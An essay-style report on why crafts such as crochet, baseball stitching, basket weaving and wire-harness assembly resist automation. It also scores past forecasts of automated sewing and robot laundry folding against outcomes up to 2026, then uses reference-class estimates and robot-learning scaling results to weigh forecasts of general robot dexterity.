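Crochet looks much like knitting, but it keeps only one loop "live", or open, at a time, while knitting keeps a whole row open (Wardle, 2026, *Evaluating Physically Grounded Procedural Reasoning in VLMs through Real-World Execution*). To make a basic stitch, the crocheter pushes a hook into an earlier stitch, draws a loop of yarn through it, then draws another loop through both loops on the hook. The next stitch can go almost anywhere in the fabric. This lets people crochet dolls and other three-dimensional shapes, but it also requires a machine to find a small opening in a dense, flexible fabric for every stitch.

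Several prototype machines can crochet, despite the popular claim, repeated in The Creative Folk's *Can crochet be done by machine?*, that none can. *Loom-Based Mechanized Crochet*, by Smith, Mitterberger and Adriaenssens, reviews the two most successful. One of them, Harvard's Croche-Matic, made cylinders of real crochet, but it often failed to catch the yarn or put its hook in the right place.

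The other, the CroMat, hangs the latest row of stitches on a line of needles, and a special needle opposite them works as the crochet hook. In 2023 it had 18 needle positions, made only flat fabric of a fixed width, and needed a person to crochet the first row by hand, according to *Design tool for automated crocheting of fabrics* (Storck, Feldmann and Kyosev, 2023). A year later it could also widen and narrow the fabric, according to *Automation of crochet technology and development of a prototype machine* (Storck, 2024). It can make three-dimensional shapes such as a double T-beam, but only if a person takes the fabric off the needles and rehangs it at the right point. Storck told K-online that the prototype also needed low-friction yarn, such as sewing thread, because the loops rub against each other.

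Smith and colleagues proposed keeping every stitch on a peg so the machine could return to any of them. Smith then built a robot arm that crochets on a loom with such pegs. In *A Novel Approach to Mechanized Crochet* (Smith, 2026), the robot made chains, slip stitches and decreases, and 74% of its slip stitches succeeded. If failures are independent, it would complete a row of ten slip stitches without a mistake only about 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finishing a 1,000-stitch piece without a mistake, it could fail on only about one stitch in 9,500.

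The popular claim is still a fair guide for shoppers. Storck points out that industrial "crochet machines" are knitting machines that roughly imitate the look of crochet, so real crochet in a shop is almost certainly handmade.

A crochet machine also needs instructions. Wardle asked four AI models to write patterns from photographs of ten simple objects, then spent about 60 hours crocheting all 40 patterns by hand. Only four of the patterns had no errors. The models might have done better with more reasoning, which Wardle had switched off or set to low. People have also already published thousands of working patterns. A harder problem for a machine builder is that nobody can reliably predict the shape of the finished piece from the pattern alone, because it also depends on the tension of the yarn.

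### The seam of a baseball

Machines do most of the work of making a baseball, but people sew the seam. An 1890 newspaper article, reproduced in Protoball's *Automated winding in baseball manufacture*, describes a machine that wound yarn around the cores of two balls at a time. Machines also cut the leather covers. Workers then soften the covers in water and mould them around the ball, according to Ask Dr. Universe (2022).

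To sew a baseball's leather cover, a worker clamps the ball in a vice and makes 108 double stitches through ready-made holes, using about 2.2 metres of thread (Discovery UK, *How are Baseballs Made?*). An ordinary sewing machine can't do this because the ball fills the space where the machine's lower thread and hook would have to go. The needles must enter and exit from the same side, pulling a long loose thread behind them, along a seam that curves around the ball.

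Inventors have long tried to mechanize the hand-stitching of baseballs. An early American patent, *Sewing-machine for base-ball covers*, describes a machine that was also meant to make the first and last stitches and fasten them together. But when the United Shoe Machinery Corporation took up the problem in 1949, existing machines still couldn't start or finish a seam without help, or vary the tension of the stitches, according to Smithsonian's *An Undercover Invention* (2010).

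United Shoe was well placed to automate baseball sewing, having once held 80% of the shoe machinery market. Its engineers divided the job into fitting the cover, threading the needles, anchoring the first stitch, lacing, and anchoring the last stitch. By 1955 they had equipment that could demonstrate these operations. The company spent $343,000 between 1950 and 1961, then stopped because some problems remained unsolved and the baseball manufacturers declined to share the cost. A company official later wrote that the machine-sewn balls looked more uniform than hand-sewn ones, but that some people thought a major-league pitcher could tell the difference and would prefer the hand-sewn ball.

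In 1950, a worker sewed five or six baseballs an hour and earned 15 to 20 cents for each. The work is hardly faster today. An experienced worker takes about ten minutes per ball, according to Huddle Up's *Why MLB’s Baseball Factory In Costa Rica Matters More Than You Think*. The Costa Rican factory that supplies the major leagues makes about 2.4 million balls a year, which at that rate requires 400,000 hours of sewing, or about 200 full-time employees.

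At 1950 rates, sewing that many balls would have cost at least $360,000, a little more than United Shoe spent on the whole project. A reliable machine could have repaid its development costs fairly quickly if manufacturers had adopted it widely. But 200 jobs is a tiny market compared with clothing, and few companies would take the risk alone. The Library of Congress (2018) describes attempts to mechanise the stitching as largely unsuccessful, which is more accurate than saying that no machine can do it.

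### Carpets and baskets

A weaver making a hand-knotted carpet wraps yarn around two neighbouring warp threads, cuts it, and moves to the next pair. After each row, the weaver passes a weft thread across and beats it down to lock the knots in place. A 2-by-3-metre carpet with 20 knots per square centimetre has 1.2 million knots. At five seconds per knot, tying them takes almost 1,700 hours.

Carpet weaving suits machines because the loom already holds the warp flat and taut. Axminster looms insert whole rows of tufts, which the weft holds in place without the traditional knot. Tufting machines are simpler and use hundreds of needles to push yarn through a ready-made backing. Factories make most carpets in these ways. Hand-knotted carpets survive mainly because some buyers are willing to pay for the handwork.

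Baskets are harder to mechanise. Willow rods are springy rather than limp, and each one tapers and bends a little differently. The weaver soaks the rods, chooses one that fits, bends it in and out of the upright stakes, and packs it down while the sides of the basket close in. Manufacturers avoided much of this work by making fruit baskets from thin strips of wood, machine-cut to a uniform size, and later by switching to cardboard and plastic. People still weave willow and rattan baskets by hand. It is unclear how well a machine could weave them, because the cheaper containers left little reason to build one.

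### Shoes and wire harnesses

An operator sews flat pieces of leather or fabric into the three-dimensional upper of a shoe. The next step is lasting, in which a worker stretches the upper over a foot-shaped form called a last and fastens its edges underneath. Skilled workers did this by hand until Jan Matzeliger patented a machine for it in 1883. The machine's pincers gripped the edge of the leather, pulled it tight over the last, and held it while the machine drove in a tack.

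Machines thus took over the three-dimensional step while people kept guiding the flat pieces. Lasting is easier in one respect, because the rigid last sets the shape and gives the pincers something to pull against. As of 2026, programmable machines with templates sew some flat parts of uppers, but operators still do much of the sewing.

A wire harness is the bundle of cables that carries power and signals around a vehicle. Machines cut the wire, strip its ends and attach metal terminals as it comes off a reel. Workers then lay the loose wires along a board and push each terminal into a plastic housing. Inserting the terminals is a major bottleneck, according to *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026). Researchers have built robots that insert single wires using cameras and touch sensors, but these methods don't transfer directly to flat ribbon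 cables. The wires in a ribbon are joined side by side, so moving one terminal also moves its neighbours.

Workers also install most harnesses in cars by hand. *AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation* (2025) lists the difficulties: the connectors have many shapes, some sockets are hard for a robot arm to reach, and the harness's position can vary by several millimetres. The project's robot plugged in five types of connector in a car's centre console, which is a small part of the job.

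### Which features sort the cases

The table compares these jobs by four features that might make a craft easier to automate. Material is captive if a machine or frame keeps hold of it from one step to the next.

| Work | Captive | Flat | Uniform product | Enough volume | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knitting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Machines |
| Lace | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly machines |
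| Embroidery | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly machines |
| Carpets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly machines |
| Winding baseballs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Machines |
| Lasting shoes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly machines |
| Sewing baseballs | Partly | No | Yes | Doubtful | People |
| Crochet | No | Often not | No | Doubtful | People |
| Willow baskets | No | No | No | No | People |
| Sewing shoe uppers | No | Only at first | No | Yes | People at machines |
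| Wire harnesses | No | No | No | Yes | Mostly people |

Whether the material is captive best separates the jobs that machines took over from those they did not. Machines do all five jobs in which the material is captive, and people do all four in which it is not. Lasting and baseball sewing fall in between, and machines took over only lasting.

The other features have clearer exceptions. Machines do winding, lasting and whole-garment knitting, even though all three are three-dimensional. Baseballs are among the most uniform products in the table, but people sew them. Machines embroider widely varied patterns, but a new pattern only changes how the frame moves, while a new shoe size changes the pieces the machine has to hold. High volume has not been enough to automate shoe uppers or harnesses.

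This result is partly circular, because yarn became captive in knitting only when Lee invented a frame that held it. Someone comparing the crafts in 1588, before his frame existed, might have put knitting among the hard cases. A fairer test is to see what happens when engineers add a holder to a craft that lacks one. The CroMat did this, and it worked for stitches that hung on its needles but needed a person to move the fabric anywhere else. Clothing is similar, since a template can hold the panels for one seam but someone usually has to rearrange them for the next.

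### Technical obstacles and handwork by choice

Hand-knotted carpets and handmade lace are poor evidence that machines lack dexterity, because machines make good substitutes and some buyers choose handwork anyway. Baskets provide little evidence either way. Crochet is technically hard to automate, but knitting machines already make a cheap alternative for most clothing, so engineers have had little commercial reason to solve the problem. A machine for sewing baseballs remains unfinished, and the market is small.

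Shoe uppers and wire harnesses are closer to clothing, because factories make them in huge numbers and buyers don't pay extra for handwork. Low wages could still partly explain why some of the work is manual, since a company can have both products made in a country with cheaper labor.

That explanation works less well for installing harnesses, which has to happen in the car factory. Car factories have used robots for decades, many of them are in high-wage countries, and installation has become a growing bottleneck and cost. Car makers therefore have the money, engineers and motive to automate it, so the fact that people still do most of it is good evidence of a technical obstacle.

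## Forecasts of automated sewing checked against what happened

Since the late 1970s, economists, officials, engineers and company founders have predicted when machines would take over handling cloth. Many gave a date or period, so their forecasts can be checked. A forecast may be about whether a machine can do a job or whether factories will use it, and a forecast that a machine could do the job isn't wrong just because no factory bought one.

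### The 1980s

Around 1979, people who followed the clothing trade began to worry that microelectronics would let rich countries automate sewing and take the work back from poorer ones. Some expected this to happen almost immediately. Hoffman checked in 1989 and found that developing countries were exporting about $20 billion of clothing a year. Some work had returned to the United States, in products such as hosiery, jeans and men's shirts, but not enough to affect the overall pattern of trade.

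Automated cutting had a larger effect. Computer-controlled cutters could prepare a repeat order within hours, which made nearby sewing more valuable. Some analysts estimated that this moved 5 to 10% of America's offshore assembly from Asia to the Caribbean, where people still did the sewing.

The Office of Technology Assessment was more optimistic about American machines, writing in April 1987 that a "fundamental breakthrough seems to have been achieved" in handling a single ply of limp material. Singer planned to begin commercial use of (TC)²'s technology late that year. The clothing maker Palm Beach was to be one of the first to use the sleeve machine, at its plant in Knoxville, Tennessee.

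There is no sign that a lasting sleeve line followed. According to Hoffman, by 1989 (TC)² had passed several prototypes to equipment makers but postponed deadlines for some of its more ambitious technical goals.

The Office of Technology Assessment was only passing on Singer's planned date, and it hedged reasonably with the word "seems". But elsewhere in the same report, it stated flatly that (TC)² had succeeded in automating sleeve production. Some of the report's evidence came from people with a stake in the project, including a Singer vice-president and the president of the clothing workers' union. The union president praised the technology to a congressional subcommittee that decided on funding, and organised labour was helping to pay for the programme.

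The report also gave a reason to doubt that the machines would find buyers. It calculated that American clothing firms' domestic sales would approach zero by 2000 if imports kept growing as they had over the previous decade. This was an extrapolation rather than a forecast, but (TC)²'s jogging-trouser machine did later lose its customers because clothing production moved abroad.

Japan's Automated Sewing System was supposed to halve production time and have a pilot plant running by 1989. The plant ran in the 1990 financial year, about a year late, which is a small delay for a project of that size. It is unclear whether the plant halved the time needed to make a blazer.

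Hoffman made two forecasts of his own, and they turned out very differently. He correctly told developing countries that they faced no imminent danger of losing clothing work to automation. He also expected machines to take over much of assembly eventually, perhaps affecting trade by the late 1990s, because clothing firms were merging into larger ones that could afford research, electronics companies were starting to work on sewing, and governments were paying for large programmes.

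He was much bolder about Japan. He expected prototypes in early 1990 and commercial production soon afterwards, and rated the chances of success as "excellent". He based this on Japan's record in other industries of choosing a market and then developing products for it. His reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate a new one) was therefore Japanese industrial projects. If he had used attempts to automate sewing instead, he would have had to count the postponed deadlines at (TC)², which he had just described.

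### Probabilities without dates

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that each of 702 American occupations could be automated. They gave hand sewers 0.99 and sewing machine operators 0.89.

Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers first judged by hand whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. An algorithm was then trained to relate those judgements to nine job characteristics, including finger and manual dexterity, and applied to the other occupations.

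The 0.89 is the estimated probability that a sewing machine operator's job could be automated, not a date or the share of operators who will lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne suggested that the occupations most at risk might become automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", or by roughly 2023 to 2033. Machines can't yet do the whole job of a sewing machine operator, but the period isn't over. Even if they still can't in 2033, the estimate won't have been proved wrong, because a probability of 0.89 allows for about one failure in nine. To test the predictions properly, we would need to compare them with the outcomes for many occupations.

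There is still reason to think the estimate was too high. The dexterity ratings describe what a job demands of a person, compared with other jobs. Lifting one ply of fabric off a stack is easy for almost anyone with practice, so it probably adds little to the rating, but engineers have struggled for decades to automate it.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) used the same probabilities in its 2016 study *ASEAN in Transformation* to estimate that 64% of textile, clothing and footwear workers in Indonesia, 86% in Vietnam and 88% in Cambodia were at high risk of automation. "High risk" meant only that a worker's occupation had a probability of automation of at least 0.7. The Cambodian figure was therefore not a forecast that nearly nine in ten garment workers would be replaced, though news reports could easily present it as one.

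Frey and Osborne gave sewing machine operators a 0.89 probability of automation, so the ILO counted all of them as high-risk. If the probability had been 0.69, the ILO would have counted none of them, and its percentages would have been much lower. Its figures therefore mostly measure how many people in each country had jobs that Frey and Osborne had already rated as automatable, and are not independent evidence that those jobs will disappear.

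### Company promises

Companies made more concrete claims. Sewbo's robot sewed a T-shirt in 2016, but ten years later the company was still raising money for a full assembly line. Three years after Adidas began opening its two Speedfactories, it announced that it would close both. Tianyuan planned a factory in Arkansas that would make T-shirts at a projected labour cost of $0.33 each, but it is unclear whether the factory ever made any.

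The boldest promise came from FoldiMate, which showed a prototype laundry-folding machine in early 2019. According to Slashdot's *The Difficulty of Creating a Laundry-folding Robot*, it was supposed to fold about 25 pieces in under five minutes, or about 12 seconds each, and cost about $980. FoldiMate never delivered a machine to customers. In 2026, Sunday's home robot Memo took a median of 133 seconds per piece, about 11 times as long as FoldiMate had promised, although Memo also has to pick the clothes up from baskets and floors.

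### When will a robot fold laundry like a shop worker?

Researchers have asked AI experts nearly the same question about cloth handling several times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey on when AI would be able to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The surveys of 2022 and 2023 used the same wording. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), lists the task as "Fold laundry".

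| Survey | Answers on laundry | Forecast | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | Median of 5.6 years | About 2022 |
| 2019 | 16 | Median chance of 55% within 10 years and 92% within 20 | Just before 2029 |
| 2022 | – | Median of 2027 | 2027 |
| 2023 | About 250 | At least a 50% chance within 10 years | 2033 at the latest |

In the 2016 survey, each person gave three years, each paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, and the median is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%. The date for 2022 comes from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay comparing the team's first two surveys. His table shortens the question to folding "as well as the best humans", which would be a harder test than the one in the survey.

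The 2019 forecast may look later partly because of how the researchers asked the question. The 16 people in the table gave a probability for a fixed number of years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that this produces later dates than asking when a given probability will be reached. For AI that outperforms people at every task, the median was 34 years when the question fixed the number of years and 17 when it fixed the probability.

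The experts also disagreed widely. In 2019, their estimates of the chance of automated laundry folding within ten years ranged from 10% to 100%, with the middle half between 27% and 90%.

To pass the test in the question, a robot must match the shop worker in quality and speed. The best robots of 2026 may be close on quality, but nobody appears to have compared Memo's folds with a shop worker's.

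But Memo is too slow. The dry cleaner quoted earlier estimated that a person folds an average load in about 20 minutes. At 133 seconds per garment, Memo would finish only nine garments in that time, and most loads are bigger. If a shop worker takes 30 seconds per garment, Memo would have to work more than four times as fast to match that. Gobano's robot is closer to a worker's speed, but it folds towels rather than garments.

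The surveys ask about feasibility, which makes the test easier. Grace, Stewart and colleagues define a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it in under a year, even if it chose not to. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions in all three of its surveys as nearly identical. A laboratory that cared only about speed might do much better than Sunday has. But folding speeds have hardly improved since 2022, so there is little evidence that a fourfold gain is less than a year away.

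As of December 2026, robots have not met the standard, so the 2016 median forecast was too early by almost five years so far. Michigan Public's *The fastest ever laundry-folding robot is here* (2022) judged that even that year's record holder was probably slower than a person. Brumfiel's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (March 2025) reported that a company had demonstrated a general-purpose robot folding laundry, but a demonstration doesn't establish whether the robot folds as fast as a person.

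About half of all milestones should arrive after their median forecast dates, so one late result is not a serious failure. Alexander found that six of the 2016 forecasts had been too early and six too late. The change between surveys is more worrying, because experts in 2022 apparently thought folding laundry was about as far off as experts in 2016 had. The expected date moved from mid-2021 to 2027, a delay of five and a half years, compared with a median delay of three years across all 32 milestones.

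### The scores

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1979 | Trade observers | Automation brings clothing work back to rich countries | Almost at once | Wrong |
| 1980s | Automated Sewing System | Pilot plant, half the production time | 1989 | Plant about a year late, time saving unclear |
| 1987 | Singer, reported by the Office of Technology Assessment | Commercial use of automatic sewing technology | Late 1987 | No lasting line |
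| 1989 | Hoffman | No imminent shift of clothing work because of automation | Short term | Right |
| 1989 | Hoffman | "Excellent" chance that Japan succeeds | Early 1990s | Wrong |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne | 0.99 for hand sewers, 0.89 for machine operators | Perhaps 2023–2033 | Not yet automatable, still open |
| 2016 | ILO | 64 to 88% of workers at high risk | A decade or two | Not a forecast of job losses |
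| 2016 | Adidas | Capacity of a million pairs a year at two plants | None given here | Closure announced in 2019 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | Laundry folding at a shop worker's standard | About 2022 | Too early |
| 2017 | Tianyuan | T-shirts with $0.33 of labour | When the factory opened | No sign of it |
| 2019 | FoldiMate | 25 items in five minutes for $980 | At launch | Never delivered |

The table probably makes forecasters look less accurate than they were, because its forecasts are not a random sample. People remember a failure like Speedfactory better than a buttonhole machine that arrived on schedule.

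### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

The people who doubted in 1968 that clothing firms would pay for automatic cutting systems were proved wrong within two decades. They misjudged what firms would buy rather than what the machine could do, and their mistake was as large as most of the optimistic ones in the table.

The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 were also far too pessimistic, though about tasks other than handling cloth. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by the time of the survey or soon afterwards. All nine came earlier than the survey's median forecasts, and the experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. The median forecast for winning at poker was 2027, although a program had already beaten leading players in 2019.

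All nine were software tasks, such as answering factual questions or writing a history essay. In 2016, the experts expected robots to fold laundry four years before AI could write a good school essay, but AI wrote the essay first.

Other pessimistic forecasts are hard to find, partly because pessimists have no product to announce or funding to apply for, so they seldom give dates. The claim that no machine can crochet has no deadline, so it could never be confirmed, and the prototypes have now disproved it. The Swedish engineer Nilsson made a more careful forecast in the 1980s when he accepted that people would have to assemble complex three-dimensional parts for the foreseeable future. Forty years later, people still do most of this assembly.

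### What the misses have in common

Several forecasters treated a demonstration as if it were nearly a product. (TC)²'s sleeve machine, Sewbo's T-shirt and FoldiMate's prototype all showed that a machine could do a task under favourable conditions. A buyer also needs to know how often the machine fails, how fast it runs over a whole shift, and how long it takes to switch to another style or fabric. Forecasters usually didn't have those figures.

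Some forecasters also assumed that once one step was solved, the rest would soon follow. A sleeve machine that could pick up a single ply still had to sew tight curves and pivot at corners, and the rest of the coat still had to be sewn. But picking up a single ply had been so hard that solving it seemed likely to make automatic sewing possible. NEDO reasoned similarly when it took the success of the blazer plant's parts section as a sign that an unmanned factory was feasible.

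Other forecasts depended on customers as much as on engineering. Even a forecaster who knew exactly when the jogging-trouser machine would be ready would have been wrong about its use.

Many of the forecasts also came from people who were building, selling or funding the machine. They know the most about the technology, but they have the strongest reasons to be optimistic. None of the company promises in the table came true as stated, and the Japanese plant was the only project to come close to its date. The forecasters who did best, Hoffman on trade and Nilsson on assembly, were judging the industry as a whole rather than promoting a product.

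### Forecasts that are still open

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Ruan, chairman of Jack | Robots as fast as workers on some mainstream lines | Mid-2027 |
| 2026 | UNTUCKit | About 50,000 bonded T-shirts a year | Autumn 2027 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Even odds that a robot can fold laundry like a shop worker | 2027 |
| October 2026 | Aitu | Robots pay for themselves in two years at average labour costs | Late 2028 for the first buyers |
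| July 2026 | Lou, general manager of Aitu | Coordinated use of robots on several tasks begins to scale up | 2028–2030 |
| November 2026 | Zhang, chief executive of Aitu | Machines can do the great majority of production steps on their own | About 2036 |

Most of these forecasts again come from the seller, and the record of such forecasts so far is a reason for some scepticism. But Aitu is in a better position than Singer was in 1987, because its robots already work in commercial factories, although still mostly in trials.

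Ruan's forecast has the earliest deadline, and whether it comes true will depend on how people measure efficiency. He told Yi that robots already nearly match or exceed workers' efficiency in basic operations such as joining two panels. On a generous reading, his forecast has almost come true. A stricter test would count good pieces over full shifts and include most of the operations that robots do on a line. The robots at Peacebird run at 50 to 70% of a worker's speed, so they would have to become 43 to 100% faster in about seven months to match a worker.

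Lou told Xinhua that 2026 to 2028 would be a period for proving robots on individual operations. The line at Shengtai already coordinates several tasks, so one more line like it would not confirm the forecast for 2028 to 2030. Stronger evidence would be ordinary factories repeatedly ordering such lines and running them without Aitu's engineers on site.

Jack itself has been more cautious with investors. On 29 October 2026, the day after Aitu's launch, it warned them that the robots were at an early commercial stage, contributed very little revenue or profit, and might not succeed on a large scale.

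Zhang's ten-year forecast, reported by Ye, is the hardest to score because the result depends on how one counts production steps. At Peacebird, more than 70% of operations belong to the easiest class. Robots could do all of these by 2036 while people still sewed in the zips and joined the sleeves. It would be fairer to measure the remaining human work in minutes per garment. By Aitu's figures, a shirt at Shengtai now takes about 14 minutes of human work.

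## What the record says about forecasts of general robot dexterity

Sewing is one of many jobs that people do with their hands, so its history might help to predict when robots will be able to do the others. This treats sewing as part of a reference class. The argument goes like this:

1. Engineers have tried to automate cloth handling since about 1979, and success would have been worth a lot of money.
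2. It took much longer than most forecasters expected.
3. The causes of the delay also affect other manual jobs.
4. Forecasts of when robots will do those jobs are therefore probably too early as well.

The third step is the weakest because the delay in automating sewing came partly from low wages and partly from the limpness of cloth. Low wages would not delay robots that do well-paid work, and most manual jobs don't involve cloth.

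Sewing also limits how soon general dexterity can arrive, and this limit doesn't depend on the third step. If general dexterity means being able to do nearly any manual job, it includes sewing, so robots can't have it before they can sew. But robots that could do half of all manual jobs would matter a great deal, and sewing might not be one of those jobs.

### From failed years to a probability

The simplest way to turn a run of failures into a forecast is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and begins by giving every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equal weight. After *n* failed years, the chance that the next year fails too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Multiplying these fractions over the next *m* years cancels most of the terms, so the chance that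 all *m* years fail is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Draper Laboratory began work on its sleeve machine in 1981. If every year from then to 2025 counts as a failure, *n* is 45, and the chance of success in the following ten years is 1 − 46/56, or about 18%.

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, an American funder of research and charity, Tom Davidson applied the same rule to AI that can do virtually any cognitive task. He found severe problems with the rule, which gives even odds of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Those odds are far too optimistic for an ambitious engineering project.

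Davidson therefore starts from a more realistic estimate. In a simple version of his method, a forecaster who initially expects even odds of success within *a* years gets a chance of success in the next *m* years of

*m* / (*a* + *n* + *m*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *a* is 1. Davidson lists 11 major scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years, so 75 would be a cautious choice for *a*.

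The table shows the chance of success between 2026 and 2035 for three values of *a* and two starting dates.

| Even odds initially expected within | Counting failures from 1981 | Counting failures from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Laplace's rule) | 18% | 67% |
| 20 years | 13% | 29% |
| 75 years | 8% | 11% |

The second starting date reflects the change from hand-written control rules to learned policies. If the earlier failures are weak evidence about robots that learn from recordings, the count should start around 2022, when such robots began to handle cloth well. The 67% isn't credible, because with only four failed years the result depends mostly on the assumption of even odds in the first year. But even with *a* set to 20, the later start more than doubles the chance.

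Some years also see much more research than others. If each trial is a fixed amount of research instead of a year, and the next ten years bring as much research as the previous 45, Laplace's rule gives a 49% chance of success within that decade (1 − 46/91). In Davidson's forecasts, counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years raised the estimates by a factor of two to four.

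Finally, the rule doesn't account for partial success. In 2026, robots loaded panels into sewing machines in a commercial factory. That year counts as a success if the goal was to do that task, but as another failure if the goal was to do a sewing machine operator's whole job. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of partial progress because he wanted a starting point that other evidence could then adjust. Since robots already do some of the work, an estimate of 18% for the whole job is probably too low, but the rule can't be used to calculate a better one.

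### Reasons to expect a long wait

Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find hard, such as playing chess, are often easy for computers, while picking up a chess piece is hard for a robot. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* traces the paradox to a 1988 book by Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. The usual explanation is that evolution made people so good at handling objects that they don't notice the difficulty.

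Moravec's paradox helps explain why forecasts of when robots will do manual work tend to be too early. People judge how hard a job is by how hard they find it, so they underestimate how hard it is for a robot to do a job such as separating one layer of fabric from a stack. But the paradox can't be used to predict when robots will manage such work, and it doesn't imply that manual work will always be hard for them.

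Rodney Brooks is a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. In September 2025, he predicted in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away from profitable use.

His main argument is about touch. Computers learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write text from huge amounts of data, but engineers had first prepared that data in ways that drew on long experience of recording and transmitting it. Nobody has comparable experience with touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and a robot that learns from video gets none of the information they provide.

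Brooks also doubts the hardware. Robots still mostly use the two-fingered gripper of the 1960s, because nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. The robot hands that Aitu bought for a trade fair wore out in a day, which supports his view.

His claim about data also has good support. RAI Institute's *Handheld robotic data collection* reports that existing training sets lack force and touch recordings on the scale robots would need, though it is less clear that robots need such recordings.

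Brooks describes a Swedish experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and took four times as long, but she still lit the match. She had also learned the skill with a sense of touch, whereas a robot that has only ever had cameras might learn to rely on other cues.

Some robots already judge force by sight. A visitor to Physical Intelligence explained in Scientific American that the company's robots do this by watching their rubber fingers bend and bread squash under a knife. This can't work when the camera can't see the contact, as in tasks where a person would feel for an object at the bottom of a bag or check with a fingertip whether a second ply has come up under the first.

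Brooks has a commercial interest because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. But part of his forecast already fits the sewing robots of 2026. He expected robots with wheels instead of legs, and often simple grippers instead of hands, to still be called humanoids. Aitu's Aini is called a humanoid and has both wheels and simple grippers. Shaw's Carnegie Mellon thesis (2026) likewise describes robot manipulation as still largely limited to simple grippers or suction cups in structured tasks.

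### Reasons to expect a short one

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called humanoid robots a "few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) makes the main argument for such optimism. Language models learned from what people have written, but nobody writes down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan. On this view, Moravec's paradox comes mostly from a shortage of data, and enough recordings of physical work would overcome it. A robot would not need a huge dataset for each new task, because skills from one task would help with others.

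Physical Intelligence tested a robot policy on a "Robot Olympics", a list of everyday tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed. The company had already trained the policy on many other tasks, and it refined the policy with less than nine hours of new data for most of the Olympics tasks. The policy succeeded 52% of the time and on average completed 72% of a task.

For comparison, the company used the same task data to train a model that could process pictures and text but had no earlier robot training. That model never completed a task and on average got 9% of the way through. This is good evidence that the other model's earlier robot training transferred to the new tasks, because both models had the same training data for those tasks.

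The same test also supports a more cautious view. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026) points out that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, and needed 176 demonstrations to learn to turn a sock inside out. In January 2026, Holson published a harder list, which included hammering a nail, catching an egg and making a bed. About eight months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. But that September, Figure's robot tried making beds in unfamiliar homes and succeeded 67% of the time, so at least one of these tasks seems partly within reach.

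Robots have since needed much less teaching. In April 2026, the American company Generalist AI introduced GEN-1, which succeeded 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with 64% for its predecessor. GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data per task, according to Robotics and Automation News. Its underlying model was trained without any robot data, using data from what The Robot Report describes as low-cost wearable devices. Skills can therefore transfer from human hands to grippers.

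Generalist AI followed four months later with a model that can attempt a task after a single demonstration. Its paper, *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, explains that the demonstration goes into the model's 30-second working memory and the model's weights don't change. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* reports 59% success on ten simple tasks after one demonstration, and 83% after brief further training on five minutes of data.

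Skild AI's S1 learns longer tasks, such as potting a plant, from one video. NVIDIA reports that S1 succeeded at about 66% of the steps in new tasks, while a similar system succeeded at 9%. At a 66% success rate per step, a robot would complete fewer than 2% of its attempts at a ten-step task, assuming the steps are independent.

### How much further data can take them

Several laboratories have measured how robots improve with more data. Many report a power law, in which the error falls by the same proportion each time the data doubles. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, includes one that Generalist found in 2025 with over 270,000 hours of recordings. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compares models trained on different shares of 20,000 hours of data, and concludes that adding data helped more than enlarging the model.

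Both results measure how well a model predicts recorded movements, which is not always a good guide to whether the robot succeeds. Two other studies measured success directly. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks kept rising as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with a similar trend on three kinds of robot. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports that success on five real-robot tasks in unfamiliar conditions rose steadily with more data.

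More data helps with generalisation, but how long this will continue is less certain. *RoboJEPA* (2026) points out that an upward trend doesn't show how much improvement is left or whether it has begun to level off. The kind of data matters too. *Physical AI* describes a study in which policies kept improving with new places and objects, while further demonstrations of the same task stopped helping. A sewing robot may therefore learn more from recordings of a hundred fabrics than from a hundred times as many recordings of one.

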